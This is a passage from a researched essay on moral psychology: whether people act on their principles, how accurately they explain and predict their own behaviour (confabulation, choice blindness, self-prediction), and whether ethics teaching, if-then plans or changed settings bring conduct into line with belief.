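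### Wanting to look fair

In the experiments so far, the situation may have changed what people wanted, but the psychologist Daniel Batson suspected that many people never wanted to follow the principle. He and his colleagues told participants to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger, who would not know that anyone had chosen. One task offered a chance to earn raffle tickets, and the other was dull and unrewarded. In the first study in *In a very different voice* (1997), 16 of 20 people took the better task for themselves, though only one said afterwards that doing so was moral.

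In the next study, the experimenters suggested that flipping a coin would be fair and left people alone with one. Ten of 20 flipped it, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task. A fair coin would produce a result that favourable only about once in 100 such experiments, so some of them must have ignored or reinterpreted the result. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) reports that people who took the better task after flipping rated the morality of their choice 7.11 out of 9, compared with 3.56 among those who did not flip.

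Batson's name for this is moral hypocrisy, the wish to appear moral while avoiding the cost of being so. He and his colleagues then varied the experiment:

- They labelled the sides of the coin "self" and "other", so that nobody could be vague about what each side meant. People cheated as before.
- They said that the stranger would learn how the tasks had been assigned. More people flipped the coin (80%), but they took the better task just as often.
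- They hung a mirror in the room to make people more aware of themselves. Those who flipped the coin now got the better task no more often than chance would predict.

*Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* contrasts hypocrisy with "overpowered integrity", in which a person sincerely means to do the right thing but gives up once they see what they would have to sacrifice. Someone might flip the coin in good faith, lose, and only then discover how much they dislike the dull task, which would be a hot-cold gap. The nine people out of ten could include both hypocrites and people whose resolve failed, since both do the same thing once the coin has landed.

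Sie doubts that the participants held the principle they broke. She imagines two people kneeling to pick up a stranger's dropped groceries. If both notice an expensive bracelet on the ground at the same moment, it would be awkward for one of them to grab it. But if one sees it before the other arrives, nobody expects that person to toss a coin for it. A participant whom the experimenters put in charge of the tasks may be more like the person who sees the bracelet first. Sie thinks people will endorse a rule simply because it is called "moral", even if they do not follow it in everyday life and have no duty to.

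The mirror result is some evidence against this, because if people did not accept the principle at all, seeing their own reflection should not have led them to obey the coin. Sie could answer that the mirror only strengthened participants' wish to look good. Either way, the fault may lie partly in what they professed, a possibility most discussions of hypocrisy overlook.

### Felt and reasoned attitudes

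In surveys, how pleasant people find an action predicts their behaviour better than how beneficial they judge it to be. Psychologists call the first an experiential attitude and the second an instrumental attitude. Conner and Norman report a 2017 meta-analysis by Hagger and colleagues that found partial correlations with behaviour of .28 for experiential attitudes and .10 for instrumental ones. A partial correlation shows how well one measure predicts behaviour among people who are alike on the other. Among people who think exercise equally good for them, those who enjoy it more therefore tend to do more of it, whereas thinking it healthier makes much less difference among people who enjoy it equally.

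Both figures fall by about half, to .13 and .05, when researchers control for past behaviour, and only the first is then statistically significant. When they also control for intentions, the .13 falls to .05 and is no longer significant. Expected pleasure seems to work mainly by shaping what people plan to do, and these results do not show feelings overriding intentions at the last moment. The studies also rely on self-reported feelings, so people can evidently say something useful about what will move them when asked how an action feels as well as whether it is good.

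### Does emotion override values or express them?

To say that emotion overrides principle assumes that the principle is what the person really values. Sometimes the feeling may be the better guide. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When he gets the chance, he cannot bring himself to do it and lies to protect Jim. Huck considers this weakness, but most readers think his affection for Jim was wiser than the principle he had learned.

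The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) argues that people who feel concern for someone in need can care about that person's welfare for its own sake. Calm thought can also serve selfish ends. Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites* describes an experiment by Piercarlo Valdesolo in which people distracted by a memory task judged their own unfairness as harshly as other people's. When people had time to think, they excused their own.

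One way to tell whether emotion overrode people's values or expressed them is to ask about their choice once they are calm again. If emotion overrode their values, they should regret the choice and keep the principle, whereas if it expressed them, they should stand by the choice and revise the principle. The 12 men who returned to their earlier answers seem to fit the first case, at least in what they said about condoms. But this test assumes that calm judgments reveal people's real values, and it would count Huck as someone whose values gave way, because he blames himself afterwards.

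A better test is whether the feeling responds to facts that matter to the choice. Huck's sympathy depends on what Jim is like and what would happen to him. The students' arousal came from photographs of strangers and gave them no information about the risk, yet it changed their answers about condoms with any new partner. This suggests that it overrode their values. An experimenter could vary how much a shock hurts, or upset people beforehand with an unrelated film, and see which changes how much they pay to prevent the shock.

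Following people for longer would also help. If pity expresses what a woman values, she should make some sacrifice to help others even on days when nothing has upset her. If it only overrides her principles, her generosity should end when the pity does. None of these experiments followed people in that way.

The people who had to decide which volunteers received a shock gave reasons that seem to fit the second reading. Some said that two people suffering together at least had each other, or that those who had already been hurt deserved a rest. The usual philosophical principles leave out such considerations, and people may not have noticed that they cared about them until they had three volunteers in front of them. However, they gave these reasons after choosing, and some may have been confabulating.

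## How accurately do people explain and predict their own behaviour?

People who explain a choice after making it may be remembering their reasons or confabulating, and they may not know which, because people who confabulate believe what they say. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot observe what caused their choices. When asked why they did something, they infer an answer from common ideas about why anyone would do it. For example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may have thought about why people generally enjoy parties and checked that he didn't dislike anyone there, without introspecting at all.

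### Causes that people fail to mention

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When he questioned them, slightly fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped nobody. All of them said that this hint had helped them and that the moving cord had not.

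In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students explained their choice by saying that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box.

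People also reported influences that did not exist. When a power saw ran outside during a film, 55% of viewers said the noise had lowered their ratings, but it had no detectable effect.

Nisbett and Wilson describe a study by George Goethals and Richard Reckman in which people even forgot views they had professed. High school students discussed whether to bus children between schools to achieve racial integration. A student working with the researchers argued against each group's view, and most of those who had favoured busing came to oppose it. They then recalled having opposed it all along, though they knew the researchers had their original answers.

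Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some of the explanations they count as mistaken may be correct. If word pairs raise the rate of an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave it would have done so anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may be their true reason. The stocking shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

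### Comparing people with outside observers

A person who correctly explains their own judgement may have guessed the cause from common-sense ideas, as a stranger could, rather than observed it. Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared people's accounts of their own judgements with the guesses of observers who knew only the general situation. If those making the judgements are no more accurate than the observers, there is no need to suppose that they had inside information.

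Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tried this with women who read an application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. The researchers calculated the actual average effects by comparing the ratings of readers who saw different versions. Observers who had not read the application guessed what effect each detail would have.

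| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy for clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Likeability | -.31 | .89 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated .98 with the actual effects. Most people know that good grades make someone seem clever. On the other three qualities, readers and observers were about equally inaccurate and made much the same mistakes. This is good evidence that both groups relied on shared ideas.

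It is weaker evidence that the readers had no inside information. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, so chance could have made it much too high or too low. The actual effects are also averages across many readers, so a woman who truthfully said the applicant's looks had not affected her would count as mistaken if they had affected most of the others. Critics later reanalysed the data with different statistical tests and found signs that readers had some access to their own reasons.

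When people and observers do equally well, the result is also hard to interpret, because they may have reached the same answer in different ways. If two people both say it is noon, one may have looked at a clock while the other guessed. The test is more informative when people do better than observers, because ideas that both groups share cannot explain the difference. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes how researchers also make this comparison with language models, using other models as the observers.

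### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people giving false explanations. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had picked it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

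People noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) immediately. The total was no more than 26% even when it included switches where people said afterwards that they had noticed something. Switches between very different faces were no easier to detect than those between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness.

Some people justified their "choice" by a feature that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original face, such as a smile when the woman in the new photograph was solemn. On average, these explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of choices they had really made, so we can't reliably judge whether an explanation is true by how convincing it sounds.

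Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect when shoppers chose between two jams or two teas and researchers secretly switched them before the shoppers sampled their choice again. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Johansson told The Digest, on The Psychologist's website, that interviews with the people who had judged faces ruled out the explanation that they were merely reluctant to say that something odd had happened. The effect also persists when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressure into account, according to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*.

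Someone who chose a blonde cannot be reporting their actual reason when they explain the choice by praising dark hair. But the card trick misled people about which face they had chosen, so it was natural for them to look for reasons in the photograph in front of them. The experiments show that people can invent a false explanation without noticing, but not how often they do this when nobody has switched anything.

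In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a more extreme case, a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. In such patients the left half usually controls speech and the right hand. The researchers showed a chicken's claw only to the left half and a snowy scene only to the right. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but the half that produced speech had no information about the snow. He explained his choice of the shovel without hesitation, saying that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

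Gazzaniga proposed that a system in the left half of the brain, which he called the interpreter, continually produces explanations of what a person does. Very few people have had the operation that cuts the main connection between the two halves, and in everyone else the halves exchange information. The patient's answer shows that a brain can produce a fluent explanation without access to the cause, but it doesn't show that healthy people usually lack that access.

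### Mistaking habit for a feeling

A habit can start an action without a fresh decision, so it may leave a person with little to remember. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, tested whether people therefore credit their feelings for actions caused by habit. They asked 112 American college students about drinking coffee. According to Jenesse Miller's *Wake up and smell the habit*, a university news article, the students said that tiredness was about twice as important as habit in making them drink it. For a week, the researchers recorded every two hours how tired the students were and whether they had drunk coffee. Habit predicted their coffee drinking as well as tiredness did.

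Mazar and Wood also ran an online experiment with 809 adults. People recalled a happy, sad or neutral event, then practised pressing two keys. Some practised one key much more than the other. The researchers then asked for help with some extra trials, and people answered using the same keys. Those who had mostly practised the key that now meant "no" were more likely to refuse. People tended to attribute their decision to their mood, although the practice had a much larger effect.

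People still made this error when the researchers paid them to be accurate, and they also made it about others' behaviour. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory, since actors and observers seem to share an idea of human action that leaves out habit.

The coffee study is less conclusive than the experiment with the keys, in which the researchers created the habit themselves. A student who has coffee at eight every morning may have started because she was tired at that hour. "I drink it because I'm tired" could then fairly explain why she drinks coffee at all, even if she drank this cup out of habit.

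### Keeping a verdict after losing the reasons

In an unpublished paper from 2000, Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues studied how people explain their moral judgements. They told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong and mentioned birth defects or emotional harm. The interviewer replied that the story ruled these out. Many students then gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, saying they just knew it was wrong and could not explain why. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He concluded that people usually condemn an act by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

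Edward Royzman and his colleagues objected in 2015 that the students in Haidt's study may have had reasons all along. Many of the people they questioned doubted that Julie and Mark would come to no harm. Someone with that doubt can still condemn the act as harmful, even if they stop arguing with the interviewer. Others thought that incest was wrong whether or not it hurt anyone, which is also a reason. After Royzman and his colleagues allowed for both groups, hardly anyone still fitted Haidt's description of people who condemn the act without a reason.

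A person might also accept that the story ends without harm and still object to the risk. Driving home drunk is wrong even when the driver hits nobody, and Julie and Mark could not have known that no harm would follow.

Later experiments by Cillian McHugh and colleagues found people who condemned the act and admitted that they had no reason, so Royzman's criticism probably does not explain every case. Like Marley-Payne's baseball fielder, a person who really is dumbfounded may still be responding to something relevant that they cannot put into words. Dumbfounding is therefore weaker evidence of confabulation than choice blindness, where the researchers know that the stated reason cannot be the real one.

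### Predicting one's own generosity

People often say they would behave better than their peers. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked whether this is because people are too generous about themselves or too cynical about everyone else. Dunning's *The paradox of knowing* (2013) summarises the results of this and later research.

| Behaviour | People's prediction for themselves | Prediction for their peers | What people did |
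|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate with a partner in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Help pick up a spilled puzzle when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Help pick up a spilled puzzle in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

People judged themselves too favourably every time. They also judged their peers too favourably, but by much less. In the puzzle study, they expected a group to reduce other people's helpfulness by 22 percentage points, close to the actual drop of 27, but to make almost no difference to their own.

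Dunning thinks that people predict their own behaviour from their intentions and character, but also consider circumstances when they predict what others will do. Some of the people asked whether they would buy a daffodil may also have understood the question as a request for a commitment, as Moran understands avowals, and declared what they meant to do. Under either explanation, asking people about their peers is a better way to estimate how many will buy a daffodil than asking them about themselves.

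The puzzle study also complicates Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain themselves and others with the same ideas. In the bystander experiments they cite, observers said the presence of other people would not affect anyone. Dunning's participants saw the situation both with and without a group, which may have made the difference easier to think of.

People who overestimate everyone's generosity may still know who is more generous than whom. In one of the voting studies, participants' predictions about themselves correlated .51 with whether they voted, while predictions by strangers who had five facts about them correlated .48. The strangers' accuracy depended partly on the participants' self-knowledge, because the facts concerned the participants' own views of the election, such as how much it interested them. The participants could describe their interest accurately but misjudged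 how often such interest leads people to vote.

The self-flattery also has limits. Research by Nadav Klein and Epley, described in Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?*, suggests that people consider themselves less wicked than others but not necessarily more virtuous. The self-flattery may also depend on culture. Dunning describes children at a summer school on Mallorca who predicted how many sweets they would give away. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave away far fewer than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave away about as many as they had predicted.

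### Evidence that people can report how they chose

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that the value of a verbal report depends on what researchers ask and when. People can usually say what they are attending to while they work on a problem. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 might say "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two", and a researcher can check this against the person's mistakes and how long the person takes. Thinking aloud may slow people down but otherwise changes little. Reports are less reliable if researchers wait too long or ask people to explain why they did something, because people may then infer what they have forgotten or never noticed.

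Nisbett and Wilson agree with Ericsson and Simon on some points, although *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, a discussion of introspection, treats their dispute as typical of a polarised field. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and deny only that people can observe the process that leads from these to a choice. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, reported an image of monkeys swinging from trees just as the solution appeared. Both sides could believe that the professor had this image and still doubt that it produced the solution.

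Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that many claims about unconscious influence rest on poor tests of what people know. In a good test, researchers ask about the information that guided the choice, ask soon afterwards, and use questions that can detect partial knowledge. Newell and Shanks think the stocking study fails the first requirement. Shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before. Position would then have affected the order in which they looked, but the immediate cause of the choice would have been their judgement of quality, as the shoppers said. They may have been right that they chose by apparent quality, but they were wrong if they saw any difference in quality, because the pairs were identical.

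The strongest evidence for accurate self-reports comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In two of the studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described in a table by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one they had picked. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each attribute, then compared these estimates with what the person said.

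| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and estimated weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| People who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The "method" is which of three common shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute, a person used, if any. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. A group of 147 decision scientists predicted that the average correlation for homes would be .44, and only three predicted a figure as high as .80.

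Morris and colleagues also used a demanding version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. Their observers saw all of another person's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights and method more accurately. The observers' average correlation was about .63 for homes and .32 for films, compared with .80 and .57 for the people who had made the choices. This suggests people have some inside information about how they choose. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts against the alternative explanation that people drew on private memories or ideas about their own tastes.

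These results are compatible with the studies of stockings and coffee. Morris and colleagues told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the table listed everything they might consider. Someone who decides to choose the bigger home every time only has to remember that rule. The study did not include hidden influences, such as where an option is placed. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others.

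Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, found much less self-knowledge. Only 12.9% of its 471 participants named the attribute that mattered most in their choices as the most important. With nine attributes, guessing would be right about 11% of the time. However, each person made only 27 choices. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that they needed a large number of choices to measure one person's weights accurately. Many of Farber's participants may have described themselves correctly but been counted as wrong because the estimates from their choices were unreliable.

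### When self-reports are accurate

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their behaviour correctly when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible, and few other causes do. Someone who has just been hit by a stranger can correctly say why they dislike him. They expected people to do worse when the cause is the order or position of the options, something that did not happen, or a detail that seems too trivial to matter. For example, people with insomnia blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked a hot room or irregular bedtimes. Delay also makes explanations less accurate, because people may forget the real cause and remember only what usually explains such behaviour.

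Training can help people explain their own judgments accurately. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers were at least partly right about how they weighed various facts, probably because they had learned explicit rules for doing so. Nisbett and Wilson think they were remembering those rules rather than observing their own thinking. This distinction matters for a theory of introspection, but a client who wants to know how a stockbroker picks shares can use the answer either way.

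Accuracy also depends on what people are judging about themselves. Simine Vazire's model in *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010) predicts that people judge their own inner states, such as anxiety, more accurately than others do. It also predicts that those who know them well are better judges of their visible behaviour, such as how funny or assertive they are. Dunning cites a study in which roommates and parents predicted more accurately than the student how long the student's romance would last.

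If Anna's colleagues want to know what she was thinking about as she left the house, or whether she felt guilty, they should ask her that morning. If they want to know whether rain or habit makes her drive, they would do better to compare what she does on wet and dry days. To predict whether she will cycle next month, they could ask someone who lives with her.

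## Can teaching, argument or planning bring conduct into line?

Bacon thought that instruction mostly changes what people say, and that changing what they do takes training, preferably from an early age and in a group. If he was right, people who study ethics for a living should have stricter principles than others but behave no better.

### Ethics professors

*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, all at American universities. The professors rated various acts on a scale from very bad to very good, then answered questions about their own conduct. The researchers could check some answers against voting records and the membership list of the American Philosophical Association. They also sent each professor up to three emails that appeared to come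 from students.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say that regularly donating blood is good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Donated in 2008 or early 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Say that not registering as an organ donor is bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
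| Have registered | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Say that not consistently answering students' emails is bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Average number of replies to the three test emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Ethicists were the least likely to call an act morally neutral, but they behaved no better overall. The three groups averaged 4.4, 4.3 and 4.5 out of seven good behaviours. The figures on conduct come from the professors' own answers, except for the email replies.

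Ethicists' behaviour also matched their stated attitudes no more closely than other people's did. Across all the topics, attitudes and behaviour correlated at .16 among ethicists and .15 in each of the other groups. The correlations varied a good deal by topic. Ethicists who thought voting important voted more often (.36), while professors outside philosophy showed almost no link (.01). For charity, the correlation between how much people thought a typical professor should give and how much they gave themselves was weaker among ethicists (.33) than among professors outside philosophy (.62).

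Some of the self-reports were clearly too favourable. Of the 122 professors who said they answered every student email and who received all three test messages, only 31% replied to all three. Some later explained that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they knew. About 40% of the philosophers who did not belong to the association said they did. Philosophers who gave at least two suspicious answers condemned dishonesty in surveys more strongly than other philosophers did.

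The figures on meat are about what one would expect if ethicists' opinions had the usual weak connection with conduct. Across the three groups, 27% of those who called eating meat bad had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47% of the rest. Applying those two rates to each group's opinions, we would expect about 35% of the ethicists and 43% of the professors outside philosophy to have eaten meat, and the actual figures were 37% and 45%. A study of this size cannot reliably detect a difference of eight points. Ethicists were also twice as likely as professors outside philosophy to say that they ate no mammal meat (27% against 13%). The survey therefore shows that ethicists differ from other professors much less in their eating habits than in their opinions, but it does not show that their opinions have no effect. There is less reason to suspect a hidden effect on organ donation,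 since the ethicists were no more likely than the others to have registered as donors.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. According to Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical*, they concluded that ethicists had stricter attitudes than other professors but did not differ from them in behaviour or consistency, except that the ethicists were more likely to avoid meat.

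Neither survey can show how studying ethics affects a person, because nobody assigned professors to their subjects at random. Ethicists may have changed their behaviour as undergraduates and not since. They may also act much as their colleagues do, whatever they come to believe.

### A class on eating meat

An experiment with students avoids some of these problems. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,143 students in introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity. Students in both groups could also watch a short film on their topic. Schwitzgebel expected the class on meat to have no detectable effect on what students bought,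 while Cokelet and Singer, who had taught the subject, expected it to lead them to buy less meat.

The researchers obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases by the 495 students who paid with their student cards. This let them measure conduct without asking anyone what they ate. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, which excluded many snacks and drinks.

In the follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer gave all 730 students the article and discussion but showed the film in only half of the discussion groups. They compared these students with 226 others who had not taken the courses. The table gives the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat.

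| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, class on meat | 52% | 45% |
| First experiment, class on charity | 52% | 52% |
| Second experiment, class with film | 51% | 37% |
| Second experiment, class without film | 50% | 47% |
| Second experiment, no class | 52% | 53% |

The share of all purchases that included meat fell from 28% to 25% after the first class and from 30% to 23% after the second. Few students, if any, became vegetarians, and receipts from the first experiment suggested only one who did. Many students apparently bought meat a little less often.

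This is good evidence that a short class can change conduct, but the researchers could not assign all students at random, and in the second experiment they had receipts for only 113 of those who took the class. They also gave students in the first experiment a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Only a third used it, and 90% of those in each group who did bought something containing meat or fish. Scientific American quoted the psychologist Nina Strohminger, who wanted the effect to be real but could not rule out some other difference between the groups. The second experiment makes a fluke less likely, because the researchers had registered their main predictions in advance.

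The reason the students bought less meat is less clear. After the second class, 54% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, up from 37%. But meat still appeared in 20% of purchases by students who agreed, compared with 26% among those who did not. If agreeing makes a difference of six points, persuading another 17% of students would reduce meat's overall share of purchases by only about one point, and it fell by seven. Either the class worked largely in other ways, or a yes-or-no count of opinions misses much of what changed, such as a student's move from firm to mild disagreement.

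Schwitzgebel suspected that students had influenced one another. All the teaching assistants who led the first discussions of meat were vegetarians, and some said so. But in the second experiment, students whose assistants ate meat cut down on it about as much as those with vegetarian assistants. Classmates' influence remains a plausible explanation. At the end of the second class, the researchers invited students to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39% did, ranging from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another. One assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

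Opinions shifted as much without the film as with it, but the film's effect on purchases is less clear. Without the film, the fall in all purchases from 30% to 25% was barely statistically significant, and the fall in larger purchases was not significant. So there is better evidence that the whole class, including the film, reduced purchases than that reading and discussion alone did.

### How long does the change last, and how typical is it?

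Schwitzgebel and his colleagues found no sign that the effect faded, but they could follow most students for only a few weeks. Andrew Jalil and colleagues followed 215 students at Occidental College for longer, after giving half of their economics classes a lecture on meat, climate and health. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the share of these students' meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then gradually rose again over the year. According to the abstract in The Vegan Society's *Research briefing*, however, the effect weakened after the first semester but remained statistically significant over the whole academic year. Jalil and colleagues later examined more than 100,000 meals over three years and found a reduction of 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal. Those longer records are the better evidence that one lecture can have a lasting effect.

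Most attempts to persuade people to eat less meat do worse. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a meta-analysis from the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab, combined 41 randomised studies that measured what people ate at least a day after the treatment began. On average, the treatments reduced consumption of meat and other animal products by only 0.07 of a standard deviation. By a rough conversion, the first Riverside class reduced meat purchases by about 0.09 on the same scale, or 0.14 for larger purchases. Adding 22 studies that narrowly missed the meta-analysis's standards raised the average to 0.20, which suggests that weaker methods exaggerate success. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, objects that the meta-analysis handled missing data badly, left out small studies unnecessarily and did not seriously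 assess the risk of bias. The average is therefore uncertain, but it is a reason not to expect every lecture to work as well as the successful ones.

Argument can fail to change even what people say. In the first Riverside experiment, the students in the charity class read Singer's argument that people should give away the money they spend on luxuries. Afterwards they were less inclined than the students who had read about meat to say they would avoid expensive luxuries. They may have resented the challenge, or realised how much they would have to give up.

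### If-then plans

People who already accept an argument may need help acting on it. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer recommends making an "implementation intention", a plan of the form "If situation Y arises, I will do X". An ordinary intention names only a goal, such as cycling to work. Someone with that goal could decide, "If I reach for the car keys in the morning, I will pick up my bicycle helmet."

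Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that such a plan strongly links a cue to a response, so that the cue starts the action. A habit works the same way, but a plan takes one decision instead of many repetitions. Seeing the keys at the door would remind Anna to cycle, so she would not have to remember her promise or weigh up the weather again.

In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests, with more than 8,000 participants, in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*. People who made if-then plans scored, on average, 0.65 of a standard deviation higher on reaching their goals than people who did not. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average planner did better than about 74% of those without a plan.

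Later estimates are lower. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) covers 642 tests, including tests of thoughts and feelings as well as behaviour. The average effect across all outcomes was 0.36. For behaviour alone it was 0.27, which puts the average planner ahead of about 61% of non-planners. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* reports that one correction for publication bias, the tendency for successful studies to be published more often, reduces the 0.36 average to 0.15, while another leaves it almost unchanged at 0.35. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, which combines 42 studies, also reports a small-to-medium effect.

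Planning therefore probably helps, though much less than the 2006 figure suggests. Even a small effect is worthwhile because making a plan takes so little effort. Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when people were highly motivated, put the plan in if-then form and rehearsed it. People who don't care about the goal have little reason to carry out the plan, so planning is a poor substitute for persuasion.

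A plan also needs a cue that the person will recognise. "If I am ordering lunch" is easy to recognise, but someone who resolves to be kinder may not notice when kindness is needed. A plan does not erase an old habit, either. In Miller's model, Anna's habit of driving would weaken only as she did something else instead, so she would need the plan most on the first few mornings.

### Changing the cues

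Anna could also hang the car keys in another room. The popcorn experiments suggest that a change of setting can interrupt a habit without changing anyone's opinion.

Canteens and shops can do something similar by listing a vegetarian dish first or serving smaller portions of meat. Reynolds, Scalco and colleagues, in *Low-agency population interventions to reduce meat consumption*, call such measures "low-agency" because they require little deliberate effort from the customer. In the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab's meta-analysis, changes of this kind had the largest average effect, but only two papers on them met its standards. Many other researchers had recorded hypothetical choices or a single meal. Someone who accepts the vegetarian lunch at a conference may eat more meat that evening, which a study of the lunch alone would miss.

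A changed setting affects people whatever they believe. It brings a student who thinks eating meat is wrong closer to acting on that belief, but it can also lead a student who sees nothing wrong with meat to eat less of it. A fall in total meat sales is therefore not enough to show that people have started to live by their principles.

### Retraining automatic reactions

Juliet's problem is harder, because she may not notice when her bias affects her judgement. Some psychologists have tried to change such automatic reactions directly. They often measure these reactions with a computer task that records how quickly people sort, for instance, black and white faces together with pleasant and unpleasant words. Scores from such tasks are called implicit measures of bias.

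In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies of ways to change implicit measures, with more than 87,000 participants. Many of the procedures changed scores on these measures, though usually by less than 0.3 of a standard deviation. They had hardly any effect on behaviour, and the changes in scores did not account for the changes in behaviour that did occur.

One possible reason is that the scores do not measure what causes biased conduct. Another is that the changes were too small or too brief to matter, since most of the studies used a single short session. Gendler expects automatic reactions to change through habit, which one session can hardly test. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a brief exercise will make people fairer just because it improves their scores.

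Juliet would do better to grade essays without seeing the students' names. This would prevent her from favouring white students she could otherwise identify by name, whether her bias was a belief, an alief or a habit. It would not help in class discussions, where she can see who is speaking. There she would need practice, or a colleague to tell her when she overlooks a good comment.

### When is argument enough?

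Dolores Albarracín and colleagues reviewed meta-analyses from many fields in 2024 to see which kinds of intervention change behaviour most. Among those aimed at individuals, giving people knowledge had the least effect. Trying to change general attitudes or beliefs did somewhat better, and teaching the skills a particular behaviour requires or changing attitudes to that behaviour did better still. Helping people form habits had the greatest effect. Among interventions aimed at people's circumstances, legal and administrative sanctions had the least effect, while social support and easier access had the most.

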